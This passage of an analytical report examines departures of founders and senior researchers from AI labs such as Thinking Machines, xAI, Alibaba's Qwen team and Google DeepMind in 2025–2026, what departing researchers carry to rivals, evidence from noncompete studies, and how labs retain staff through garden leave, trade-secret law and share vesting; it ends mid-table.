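How many founders Thinking Machines has lost depends on who counts as a founder. Veeravalli lists six co-founders, all from OpenAI, three of whom had left by January 2026. Tulloch went to Meta, while Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI. The Next Web used a wider group of "founding members" and by April counted five who had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. According to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch story, seven went to Meta.

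The January departures followed a dispute over who should decide what the company worked on. Veeravalli writes that Zoph, Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz asked Murati to give Zoph the final say on technical questions. She replied that she was unhappy with his recent productivity. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta. Murati dismissed Zoph on 14 January. Less than an hour after she announced his replacement, OpenAI announced that it had hired all three. Zoph left OpenAI again in June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

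Thinking Machines had not released a model before these people left, so its later scores cannot show a decline. When it released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, the company itself said that "it is not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). Inkling's smaller version scored 12 points below the record. Z.ai, an established Chinese lab, had been 10.5 points behind a month earlier, so Inkling's result was respectable for a first attempt.

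Thinking Machines also found replacements. Soumith Chintala, who helped create the widely used AI software PyTorch, came from Meta and became chief technology officer. By spring 2026 the company had about 140 employees and a multibillion-dollar deal to rent computing power from Google. It might have produced a better model sooner with its original team, but it would probably still have trailed the leaders because it was young and had less computing power.

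Losing founders may have made it harder to raise money. In November 2025, a month after Tulloch left, the company was discussing a new investment at a valuation of $50 billion. In April 2026 it was still valued at $12 billion, the same as the previous summer. Investors may have worried about the January departures, but they could equally have been unwilling to pay four times as much for a company with one product and no model.

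### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that six of these co-founders had left. By mid-March only two remained, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Those two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had reportedly left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

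The departures began slowly. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang followed in January 2026. In February 2026, Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba resigned within about a day of each other. The remaining five left over the next seven weeks.

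xAI was already slipping by then. Grok 4 had been within a point of the record in July 2025. Grok 4.20 was four points behind when it came out in February 2026, a week after Wu and Ba resigned, so they had been there for most of its development. In July Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind, and Grok 4.6 reduced that to 6.3 in August. Over the six months from February, xAI's best score rose by four points while the record rose by six. Its models kept improving without any of its founders except Musk, but at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

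Stanford HAI (2026) reported that in March 2026 xAI ranked second, just behind Anthropic, on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. That same month, Musk said xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The ranking and Musk's criticism may both be accurate, because a model can give answers that people like and still be poor at long programming tasks.

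Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands for better performance, which suggests that weak results helped cause the departures. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, just before the main wave of departures. The merger brought money and engineers but probably disrupted work. The Next Web argues that no amount of money can rebuild a research culture once its creators have left. The progress from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6 is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, though xAI has not regained the position it held in July 2025.

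### Alibaba's Qwen team

Lin Junyang, who had led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models since 2022, resigned on 3 March 2026. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* names Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, among the others who left at about the same time. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned too. The loss looked serious because Qwen's core team had only slightly more than 100 people, compared with nearly 2,000 in the equivalent group at ByteDance. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* quotes an investor who thought Qwen "could be delayed by at least six months to a year" if the group really left.

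No such delay has appeared in the scores. Alibaba's best score rose nine points between February and August, while the record rose six. Other Chinese developers are a useful comparison because they faced similar limits on buying chips. Moonshot AI went from 6.9 points behind the record in January to 5.2 in July, DeepSeek from 6.6 in December to 7.3 in August, and Z.ai from 10.0 in February to 10.5 in June. Alibaba narrowed its gap by more than any of them, although the others may have had less publicized departures.

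Qwen continued to improve in the autumn. Alibaba released Qwen4 Max in November, and it scored 1,809 on the same Artificial Analysis test of work tasks, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder.

Extra resources may have made the harm from losing Lin harder to see. Employees had complained that outside customers could buy Alibaba's computing power more easily than its own researchers could get it. After Lin left, the chief executive, Eddie Wu, created a task force to gather resources for Qwen from across the group, according to a letter published by VentureBeat. If the team received much more computing power, it could have improved faster than before despite the harm from the departures.

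Before Lin resigned, Alibaba had also brought in Hao Zhou, an experienced researcher who had worked on Gemini 3 at Google DeepMind. Zhou arrived in January, and staff expected him to lead post-training. Lin resigned during a reorganisation that split up his team's work. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, reports that Alibaba had put Lin in competition with another group working on the same project. The managers who made these changes had presumably considered how Qwen would continue if Lin objected.

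Lin may become a competitor to Alibaba. In August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai AI agent company whose investors include Tencent, as The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* reports. The scores in the table are too early to show any effect on Alibaba.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

Google's losses that summer were the most prominent. In June Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced he was going to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

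On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him. Dean and Vinyals had been two of Gemini's four leaders, and after they left only Koray Kavukcuoglu remained. The same day Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory.

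These departures affected Google differently. OpenAI and Anthropic gained Shazeer and Jumper. Hassabis remained available for advice. Alphabet invested in Dean's company, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), and Google Cloud supplies the company's computing power, so Google could still profit from what Dean's team discovers.

Google had fallen behind before any of them left. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025, but by early June 2026 Google's best model was almost eight points below the new record. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) says Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) explains that Google had apparently scrapped the underlying model and rebuilt it because it was poor at coding.

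Kan, Brookhart and colleagues blame slow management and Google's decision to sell so many of its own AI chips to competitors. They calculate that more than 20% of the chips Google will ship from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. They also mention earlier departures from the reinforcement learning teams, so losing less famous people may have contributed to the decline before the summer.

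Two days after the August announcement, the same analysts put Google's chance of ever leading again at zero. FutureSearch expected less damage from the departures but thought Gemini 4 would probably arrive in June 2027. Both forecasts were wrong. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon topped Artificial Analysis' main index on 28 October.

Extending Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting models to mid-October gives about 167 points. Argon scored 166, close to what would be expected of a leading lab's model. Google had made up most of the ground it lost in the spring.

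This success is weak evidence that Google can do without the people who left. Google was already running pre-training for Gemini 4 in July, so it must have settled much of the design before then. Dean, Vinyals and Le were still there, and Shazeer had left only weeks earlier. A team that included all four must therefore have made many of the decisions behind Argon's strength.

Argon shows that the remaining staff could finish the work, since much of the later training and testing took place after the August departures. A better test would be a model that Google began designing after August. If that model takes as long as earlier generations did, it may not appear until well into 2027. Even then, the effects of the loss might take years to show, as they did for the colleagues of eminent scientists who died.

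### Zeki's count of who moves where

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two.

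| Company | Hires per departure | Period | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind looks weakest here partly because it is growing more slowly. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 20 of them. A lab that doubles in size has to hire 120 people, or six for each departure, while one that grows by 20% hires 40, or two for each departure. Those ratios are close to OpenAI's and DeepMind's, even though both hypothetical labs lose staff at the same rate. The Next Web even quotes a higher retention rate for DeepMind (78%) than for OpenAI (67%). Fast growth doesn't fully explain Anthropic's ratio of 22. If Anthropic lost staff at the same rate as the hypothetical labs, its 152% growth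 would require only 8.6 hires for each departure, which suggests that unusually few people leave.

Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere or founded companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the tracked labs' hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share had dropped to 18.6%. Zeki recorded no sharper fall for any major lab in any region.

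Zeki also reports that DeepMind is losing ground in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Of the people who left in the past year, 19.2% specialized in these areas, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but it may be a loss only in proportion. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures. Zeki's figures don't show whether the new specialists were less experienced. DeepMind also lost ground in computer vision and gained it in robotics and machine learning for science.

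AlphaFold is a clearer case of a team breaking up. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects within the previous year, so even those who stayed were doing much less work together.

Some people never post a public profile, others update theirs months late, and Zeki may undercount the staff at these companies. It excludes managers and executives, so Hassabis' change of role would not appear. It also counts everyone equally, from a new graduate to a researcher who directs a training programme. The data are good evidence of where people are moving but cannot show how much any lab's work suffered.

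### Which came first?

People often leave because their lab is already struggling. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had left partly because of frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale, rivals' pay, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. At Meta, the disappointing reception of Llama 4 came before the reorganisation that drove LeCun out.

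Success can also cause departures, because competitors recruit more from a lab that is doing well and its employees can more easily raise money for companies of their own. OpenAI in 2024 fits this description. FutureSearch describes a count by Mike Frantzen of 157 model releases and 171 personnel moves, in which labs that lost more senior people went on to build better models than other labs of similar standing. This is presumably because successful labs lose more people, not because losing senior staff improved the models.

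Comparing labs makes departures look more harmful than they are if people tend to leave struggling labs, and less harmful if they tend to leave successful ones. The result could therefore depend heavily on which labs are included.

The public record mostly shows what happens when famous people leave, and those departures are not necessarily the ones that hurt a lab most. Reporters notice when a Nobel laureate or a co-founder leaves, but a lab may depend just as much on an engineer who knows why training runs fail and whom few outsiders have heard of. Frantzen concluded from his count that a lab's lasting advantage lies in its training software and in hundreds of mid-career staff whose names never reach the press.

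### Large labs and start-ups

Start-ups have had more trouble keeping their founders. Fortune (2026) points out that they can rarely match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer, and that employees may see their shares as riskier. Verdict reports that Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, which he had founded with Sutskever, for Meta in June 2025, after Meta's attempt to buy the company failed. It also reports that three of the five founders of H Company, a French start-up, left over what they called operational differences.

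A departure should matter more in a small company, where one person may be the only specialist in an area and investors may have invested mainly because of the founders. But this can't be tested against the start-ups' results, because most had no model to evaluate before their founders left. Their most visible losses are the people themselves and perhaps some investors' confidence.

OpenAI had enough money, computing power and remaining talent to stay ahead after losing much of its leadership. Qwen's case suggests that a team of about 100 can also recover if its parent company can send it more people and chips. But resources do not guarantee recovery. xAI had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips and SpaceX's backing, yet six months after its main departures began, it was still further behind than it had been before them.

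## What does a departing researcher carry to a rival, and does that speed up the whole field?

When Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026, Google lost his work, and OpenAI gained it along with whatever he remembered about how Google builds Gemini. Studies of scientists who died can measure only the loss, because those scientists did not join a rival. Studies of inventors who changed employers suggest that firms do learn from the people they hire, although much of the knowledge stays with the recruit. In frontier AI, rivals have often matched a new method within months of seeing it in a product. A single move therefore probably affects who is ahead more than how fast the best models improve.

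### What a researcher can take

Someone who leaves a lab could copy its code and documents, which is usually unlawful. Even without copying anything, they remember the results of unpublished experiments and which ideas failed. They also keep the general skills they gained from training large models, which are useful to other employers.

How much a person can carry in their head depends on the method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that drew on 20 experts (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that some valuable techniques take only a few sentences to explain. Its example is the attention mechanism central to the transformer, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system, by contrast, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A former employee could describe how it works, but the new employer would have to rebuild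 it.

A recruit who brings no new ideas can still help a lab by knowing what failed. Reinmuth and Rockall, two economists who study inventors' moves, include abandoned ideas and failed experiments in the tacit knowledge that inventors carry. In the earlier example, a lab had ten proposals, two of them good, and could test only four, so it found 0.8 good ideas on average. If a recruit can rule out four of the bad ones, the lab chooses from six and finds 1.3 on average. However, an idea that failed at one lab may work at another with more computing power or better data.

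The new employer also needs the means to use what it learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The same researcher's knowledge may therefore be more useful to another frontier lab than to a small start-up.

### What employers learn from recruits

Economists often trace ideas through patents, because each patent lists earlier ones that it builds on. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, looked for engineers who had patented chip inventions at American firms and later at Korean or Taiwanese ones. They found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after removing doubtful cases. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations to earlier patents. For each cited patent, the researchers chose a comparison patent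 of the same type and age that the engineer had not cited. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer significantly more often than the comparison patents did.

Samsung's history shows what such recruits can do for a company that is behind. It entered the market for advanced memory chips in 1983 and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it hired engineers from companies such as IBM and Intel. Some Korean firms paid recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. The new laboratory helped Samsung master the design and production process for a 64-kilobit memory chip in six months, although competitors had predicted that it could not make one within three years. By 1994 Samsung had become the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip.

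Hiring was only part of the reason Samsung caught up with the industry's leaders. It also licensed its first designs from the American company Micron, got help from equipment makers and spent 12.6% of its 1987 sales on research and development. Catching up took 11 years, far longer than the gaps between today's AI labs.

A companion study, *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), examined when firms learn most from engineers who move. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the firm was less tied to its own past methods, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. By this reasoning, Anthropic may have learned more new techniques by hiring John Jumper, who built a system for predicting protein structures, than it would have from another specialist in language models, though he would not necessarily do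 more to raise its models' scores.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, found a weakness in earlier studies of this kind. Firms tend to hire people whose work they already use, so they would probably have cited some of it anyway. To address this, the paper compared citations before and after each move, using similar patents to allow for other changes. After a firm hired an inventor, its citations to that person's earlier patents roughly tripled, from 0.014 to 0.040 per patent per year. The comparison still can't rule out that firms hired people in fields they were about to enter.

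Recruits themselves accounted for almost half of the increase, and their share stayed high over time. Colleagues who had not collaborated with them accounted for only about a third. A firm that hires an inventor may therefore lose much of the benefit if that person leaves. Knowledge probably spreads faster inside an AI lab, where many people work on the same model and share code, but nobody has measured this.

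The old employer can also learn from a departure. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) found in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that had hired them. Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2011) studied Danish firms in *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* and attributed a similar gain to leavers staying in touch with former colleagues. When someone left for another innovative firm, this gain outweighed the disruption and lost knowledge, and the two employers together produced more patents than before.

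### How long a method stays exclusive

A researcher's private knowledge loses its value to a rival once the rival can get it some other way. Buck tried to estimate how long that takes in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck guesses that working inside a frontier company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median answer from company staff Buck asked was similar. But the estimate is about information that helps make AI safe, and it compares what an insider learns with what a well-connected outsider already hears. A rival's engineers might value training details more.

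Buck also gives examples of how long labs kept particular advances private. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how labs with less computing power try to keep up.

| Advance | How long it stayed private or unmatched | What ended this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months after OpenAI finished pre-training | OpenAI released it |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | At least 10 months before release, and about 4 more until DeepSeek's model scored higher | OpenAI's release showed that the method worked |
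| Chinchilla scaling laws, rules for balancing a model's size against its training data | Not known | OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google DeepMind published them |
| AlphaFold 2 | About 7 months after release | A small academic team came close to reproducing it |

Reasoning models are a useful test of whether staff moves spread a method quickly. During the ten months when OpenAI kept its work private, Ilya Sutskever left and John Schulman moved to Anthropic. No rival released a comparable model before OpenAI did, but several did within months of its launch. Schulman moved only weeks before the launch, so even if he had explained everything, Anthropic would not have had time to train a model before then. The timing still suggests that seeing the method succeed prompted rivals to act. Buck has heard that OpenAI was secretive about the method but wrongly assumed that other companies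 already knew it.

Labs also reach similar results independently. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and does not suggest that Z.ai borrowed from Anthropic's model. Z.ai must have done nearly all the work before Opus 4.6 came out, because training a large model takes months. Close release dates are therefore poor evidence of leaked methods.

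Rivals can also copy what a model does without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, a lab trains its own model on another model's answers. Epoch AI estimates that this could cut the computing power needed for similar abilities several-fold, and considers it the most convincing explanation for how poorer labs might keep up. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from its use of Claude, compared with the roughly 4 billion used to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models.

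In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic blames distillation and the evasion of chip export controls for keeping Chinese labs close. It argues that stopping both might give the United States and its allies a 12-to-24-month lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures, but a separate analysis by Epoch AI also suggests that distillation matters.

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. This lag reflects computing power and distillation as well as methods, so it does not measure how long a typical secret lasts. But if closed labs had kept very important methods secret for years, the lag would probably be longer.

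Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a lead of t months in methods is roughly equivalent to having 2^(t/8) times as much computing power. A lead of 2.5 months is equivalent to 24% more computing power, and a lead of four months to 41% more. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need a lead of about 27 months to make up the difference.

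This supports Epoch AI's view that staff moves and copying cannot close a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a lab that knew exactly what to do would need about three months for a new training run, while its rivals kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. But a 24% advantage could change which of two labs with similar resources is ahead.

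Staff moves probably matter most for methods that rivals can't work out from a finished product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that it reasons, but a small change to the training process may be invisible from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some advances to stay exclusive for weeks and others for years. A recruit who knows one of the longer-lasting secrets could be worth far more than Buck's average suggests.

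### Does mobility increase innovation?

Job changes could help or harm the field as a whole, even if they help individual labs. A researcher with too few chips can test more good ideas at a richer lab. Someone who knows two labs' methods may combine them in a way that neither lab would have tried. But each move breaks up a working team, and companies may invest less in research if employees can take the results to a competitor.

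The best evidence on which effect is larger comes from noncompetes, contract terms that bar a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Most American states enforce them, but California generally does not. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston, because engineers in California could carry ideas between firms or start their own. Singh and Agrawal note that average staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms exceeded 35% a year in the 1970s. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the law.

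Later studies tested parts of Gilson's argument. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, but not in its other industries. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) studied Michigan, which began to allow noncompetes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Inventors' job mobility in Michigan then fell relative to that in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, and it fell more for inventors with specialised skills. These studies show that the law affects who moves, but they do not show whether more movement leads to more innovation.

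*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examines how enforcing noncompetes affects patenting, using every change in state enforcement from 1991 to 2014. It compares patenting in states that changed their rules with patenting in states that did not, giving more weight to frequently cited patents. An average-sized increase in enforcement reduced patenting by 16–18%, and the effect lasted at least ten years.

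Stricter enforcement of noncompetes led companies to invest more in research and other intangible assets, as defenders of noncompetes predict, but they still produced fewer patents. The decline was twice as large for patents that built on other American firms' work as for patents that did not, which suggests that ideas were spreading less. Patenting also fell most in the technologies where worker mobility fell most. To check whether firms had merely switched from patents to secrecy, Johnson and colleagues looked at pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where firms patent almost everything, and found a similar decline. They also found no change in how often firms reported relying on trade secrets.

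To check whether innovation had just moved to states with weaker enforcement, the researchers compared technologies by how much of their patenting had been in states that later changed their rules. They estimate that if every state tightened enforcement by the average amount, patenting in a typical technology would fall by 23%. That is slightly more than the fall within a single state, so moves between states don't explain the loss.

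Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, reached a similar result using a different record of legal changes. They first estimated a 13% fall in patenting, and a later summary put the fall in corporate patenting at about 14% within five years. The share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31%. Patenting fell by 32% in young technological fields, compared with 13% in older ones. If AI follows the pattern of other young fields, mobility could be especially important there.

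The two teams disagree about start-ups. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduced the number of new businesses and had an especially large effect on start-ups' patents. Reinmuth and Rockall found little change in patenting by new firms and attribute most of the decline to established firms. Other work finds benefits from noncompetes. Conti (2014), as summarised by Johnson and colleagues, found that firms in Texas and Florida took on riskier research projects when enforcement became stricter. *Worker Mobility, Knowledge Diffusion, and Non-Compete Contracts* (Liu, 2023) models the trade-off behind these disagreements. In the model, noncompetes encourage research because an innovating firm can demand payment when it loses a worker, but they slow the spread of knowledge by discouraging new firms.

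These findings make it likely that mobility has sped up AI development overall, but they do not show by how much. Many frontier researchers work in California, where noncompetes are already weak, and patents are a poor measure of progress in training large models. Computing power also limits how many ideas a lab can test, so testing a new idea may only mean putting off another. Most of these studies treat more innovation as a benefit, but it could increase the danger if more capable AI arrives before people know how to control it.

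### Departures that create competitors

Researchers who leave to found a company spread knowledge and also add a competitor. Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025), in *Born Different*, used American patent records to study new firms whose first patent listed an inventor from another firm (the "parent"). These companies grew faster and survived longer than other new firms, and those with technologically stronger parents produced better inventions. The parents' innovation fell compared with that of firms whose inventors had moved to existing companies, but it recovered over about five years.

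Baslandze and Vardishvili then built a model of the economy to weigh the new firms' gains against their parent companies' losses. In the model, companies founded this way account for 37% of productivity growth, and removing noncompetes would raise annual growth by 0.10 percentage points, even after allowing for established firms' weaker incentive to invest. The new firms in these data could usually start without the billions of dollars a frontier lab needs, so the result may not apply to AI labs in general.

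Anthropic is the clearest case of a departure creating a frontier competitor. Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. A press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* traced the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Safety was a major part of the dispute, but Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer, also describes personal slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman. The Decoder summarises Hagey's account in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

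Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic's founders had no idea at first how or when the company would make money (Kahn, 2025). But they intended to build powerful models. When Anthropic announced its first large investment in May 2021, it said its research would help build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The founders wanted to study safety on advanced models and to influence other developers by example.

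Critics argue that this plan intensified the race, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, and OpenAI might well have felt less pressure if its former staff had not built its closest rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team also raises the risk of disaster when every team's capabilities are public.

Anthropic's defenders reply that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. They point to the safety policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after Anthropic's. Anthropic has also lobbied for rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. It told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had advocated a national transparency standard for all AI developers. A group of safety researchers with no frontier model might have had less influence over companies and lawmakers.

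However, similar policies do not prove that one company caused the others to act. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that all the labs faced the same regulatory pressure, which could have led them to similar policies anyway. Competition also helped weaken Anthropic's own policy, which no longer includes the original promise to pause. Anthropic's founders had intensified that competition by creating another leading lab.

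Both views can be partly right. Anthropic's founding clearly shortened OpenAI's lead, but its effect on other companies' standards is harder to separate from the effects of politics and public concern. Its effect on the pace of the field is even less clear. Without Anthropic's models, the record on the Epoch index in November 2026 would have been only slightly lower, because OpenAI's best model scored almost as high. But OpenAI might have moved more slowly without competition from Anthropic, or faster if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

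### The lead and the overall pace

A researcher's move to a rival can shrink the leader's advantage without speeding up progress at the frontier. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year, and a follower is four months, or 4.7 points, behind. If hiring someone from the leader cuts the delay to 2.5 months, the gap shrinks to 2.9 points, but the leader's models still improve at the same rate. The frontier would speed up only if the leader worked faster in response, or if the follower used what it learned to overtake the leader.

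Other moves can speed up the field without changing the size of the lead. If two labs are level and each has a different method worth three points, exchanging researchers could let both labs use both methods. Each would gain three points, and the gap would stay at zero. This requires that the methods work together and that the labs have the computing power to use them. The noncompete studies suggest that labs would lose this kind of gain if researchers stopped moving.

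A researcher who moves from a lagging lab to a richer leader could both widen the leader's lead and speed up progress at the frontier. If the same person left the leader to found a company, the lead might shrink at once, but progress at the frontier could slow until the new company had enough money and chips to contribute. Anthropic took about three years to end OpenAI's lead, and most start-ups never reach the frontier.

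These effects could grow if labs kept their strongest models internal. Buck expects competition to shorten the time models stay internal before release for now, but thinks a lab that pulled far ahead by using AI for its own research might release less and share less gossip. Rivals could then learn little from its products, and departing researchers would be one of the few remaining sources of its methods. One researcher's move to a rival could erase much more of the lab's lead than it does today.

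## How do developers keep their people and secrets, and what does that cost?

In California, where many frontier researchers work, a lab can't stop its staff from joining a rival. But it can sue people who take documents, promise shares to those who stay, and limit what each employee knows. These methods cost money, and some also discourage staff from speaking up or make it harder for outsiders to judge how safe a lab's models are.

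### Noncompetes and garden leave

California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. In 2008 its supreme court held in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* that even a narrow one is void. Since January 2024, noncompetes have also been void under state law wherever the employee signed them, though a court in another state may disagree. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a company that buys a start-up outright can bar the founders from immediately setting up a competitor.

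The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide in April 2024. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect. In September 2025 the FTC dropped its appeal and chose to challenge individual employers instead, which left states to decide whether noncompetes are generally allowed.

English courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. British employers also use garden leave, in which a departing employee is still paid but may not work for anyone else. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had six-month noncompetes for some of its British staff and year-long ones for some senior staff, and paid people during that time.

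Such a wait probably protects most of what a typical researcher knows. If insiders are only about 2.5 months ahead of outsiders, as Buck guessed, most of that advantage will be gone after six months. But DeepMind has to pay someone who does no work, and the researcher returns to a field that has advanced in the meantime. People choosing between jobs in London and San Francisco may also see the restriction as a reason not to choose London. In November 2025 the British government began consulting on options for reforming noncompetes, including a limit on their length and a complete ban.

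### Trade secrets and agreements not to hire

Trade-secret law lets people change jobs but limits what they can take with them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses it. A list of failed experiments can qualify, but a researcher's general skill does not. The act also bars courts from preventing someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

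Copying files is much easier to prove than remembering a result. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he started a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

xAI has had less success against a rival lab. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026 Lin dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets.

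Lin's decision suggests that a lab is not automatically responsible when its recruits take files from their old employer. A lab that wants to sue a rival needs evidence from inside the rival, which it usually can't get before the case begins. Individual employees are easier to sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may also deter some from leaving even if they have taken nothing, since few people can afford a long case against a large company.

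Labs could save a lot of money by agreeing not to recruit from each other, but competition law forbids it. In 2010 the US Justice Department acted against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 employees. The department has since warned that companies can face criminal charges for these agreements. The European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in June 2025, partly for agreeing not to hire each other's staff.

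### Salaries and vesting

Salaries at the labs are high, but shares can be worth much more. Anthropic's staff software engineers, a senior grade, earn a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000, according to Fore (2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Microsoft reportedly offered top engineers more than $400,000 a year and nearly $2 million in shares on joining (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*). The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on share-based pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue.

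Shares help developers keep employees because of vesting, the schedule by which promised shares become an employee's own. Grants commonly vest over four years. Nothing vests in the first 12 months, a wait known as a cliff, after which a quarter of the shares vest at once and the rest vest monthly.

Suppose an employee receives 48,000 shares on these terms, so that 1,000 vest for each month of work. Anthropic (2026) sold shares at $83 when it listed on the stock market that November, and at that price the whole grant is worth just under $4 million before tax.

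| When the employee leaves | Value kept with a 12-month cliff | Value kept with no cliff |
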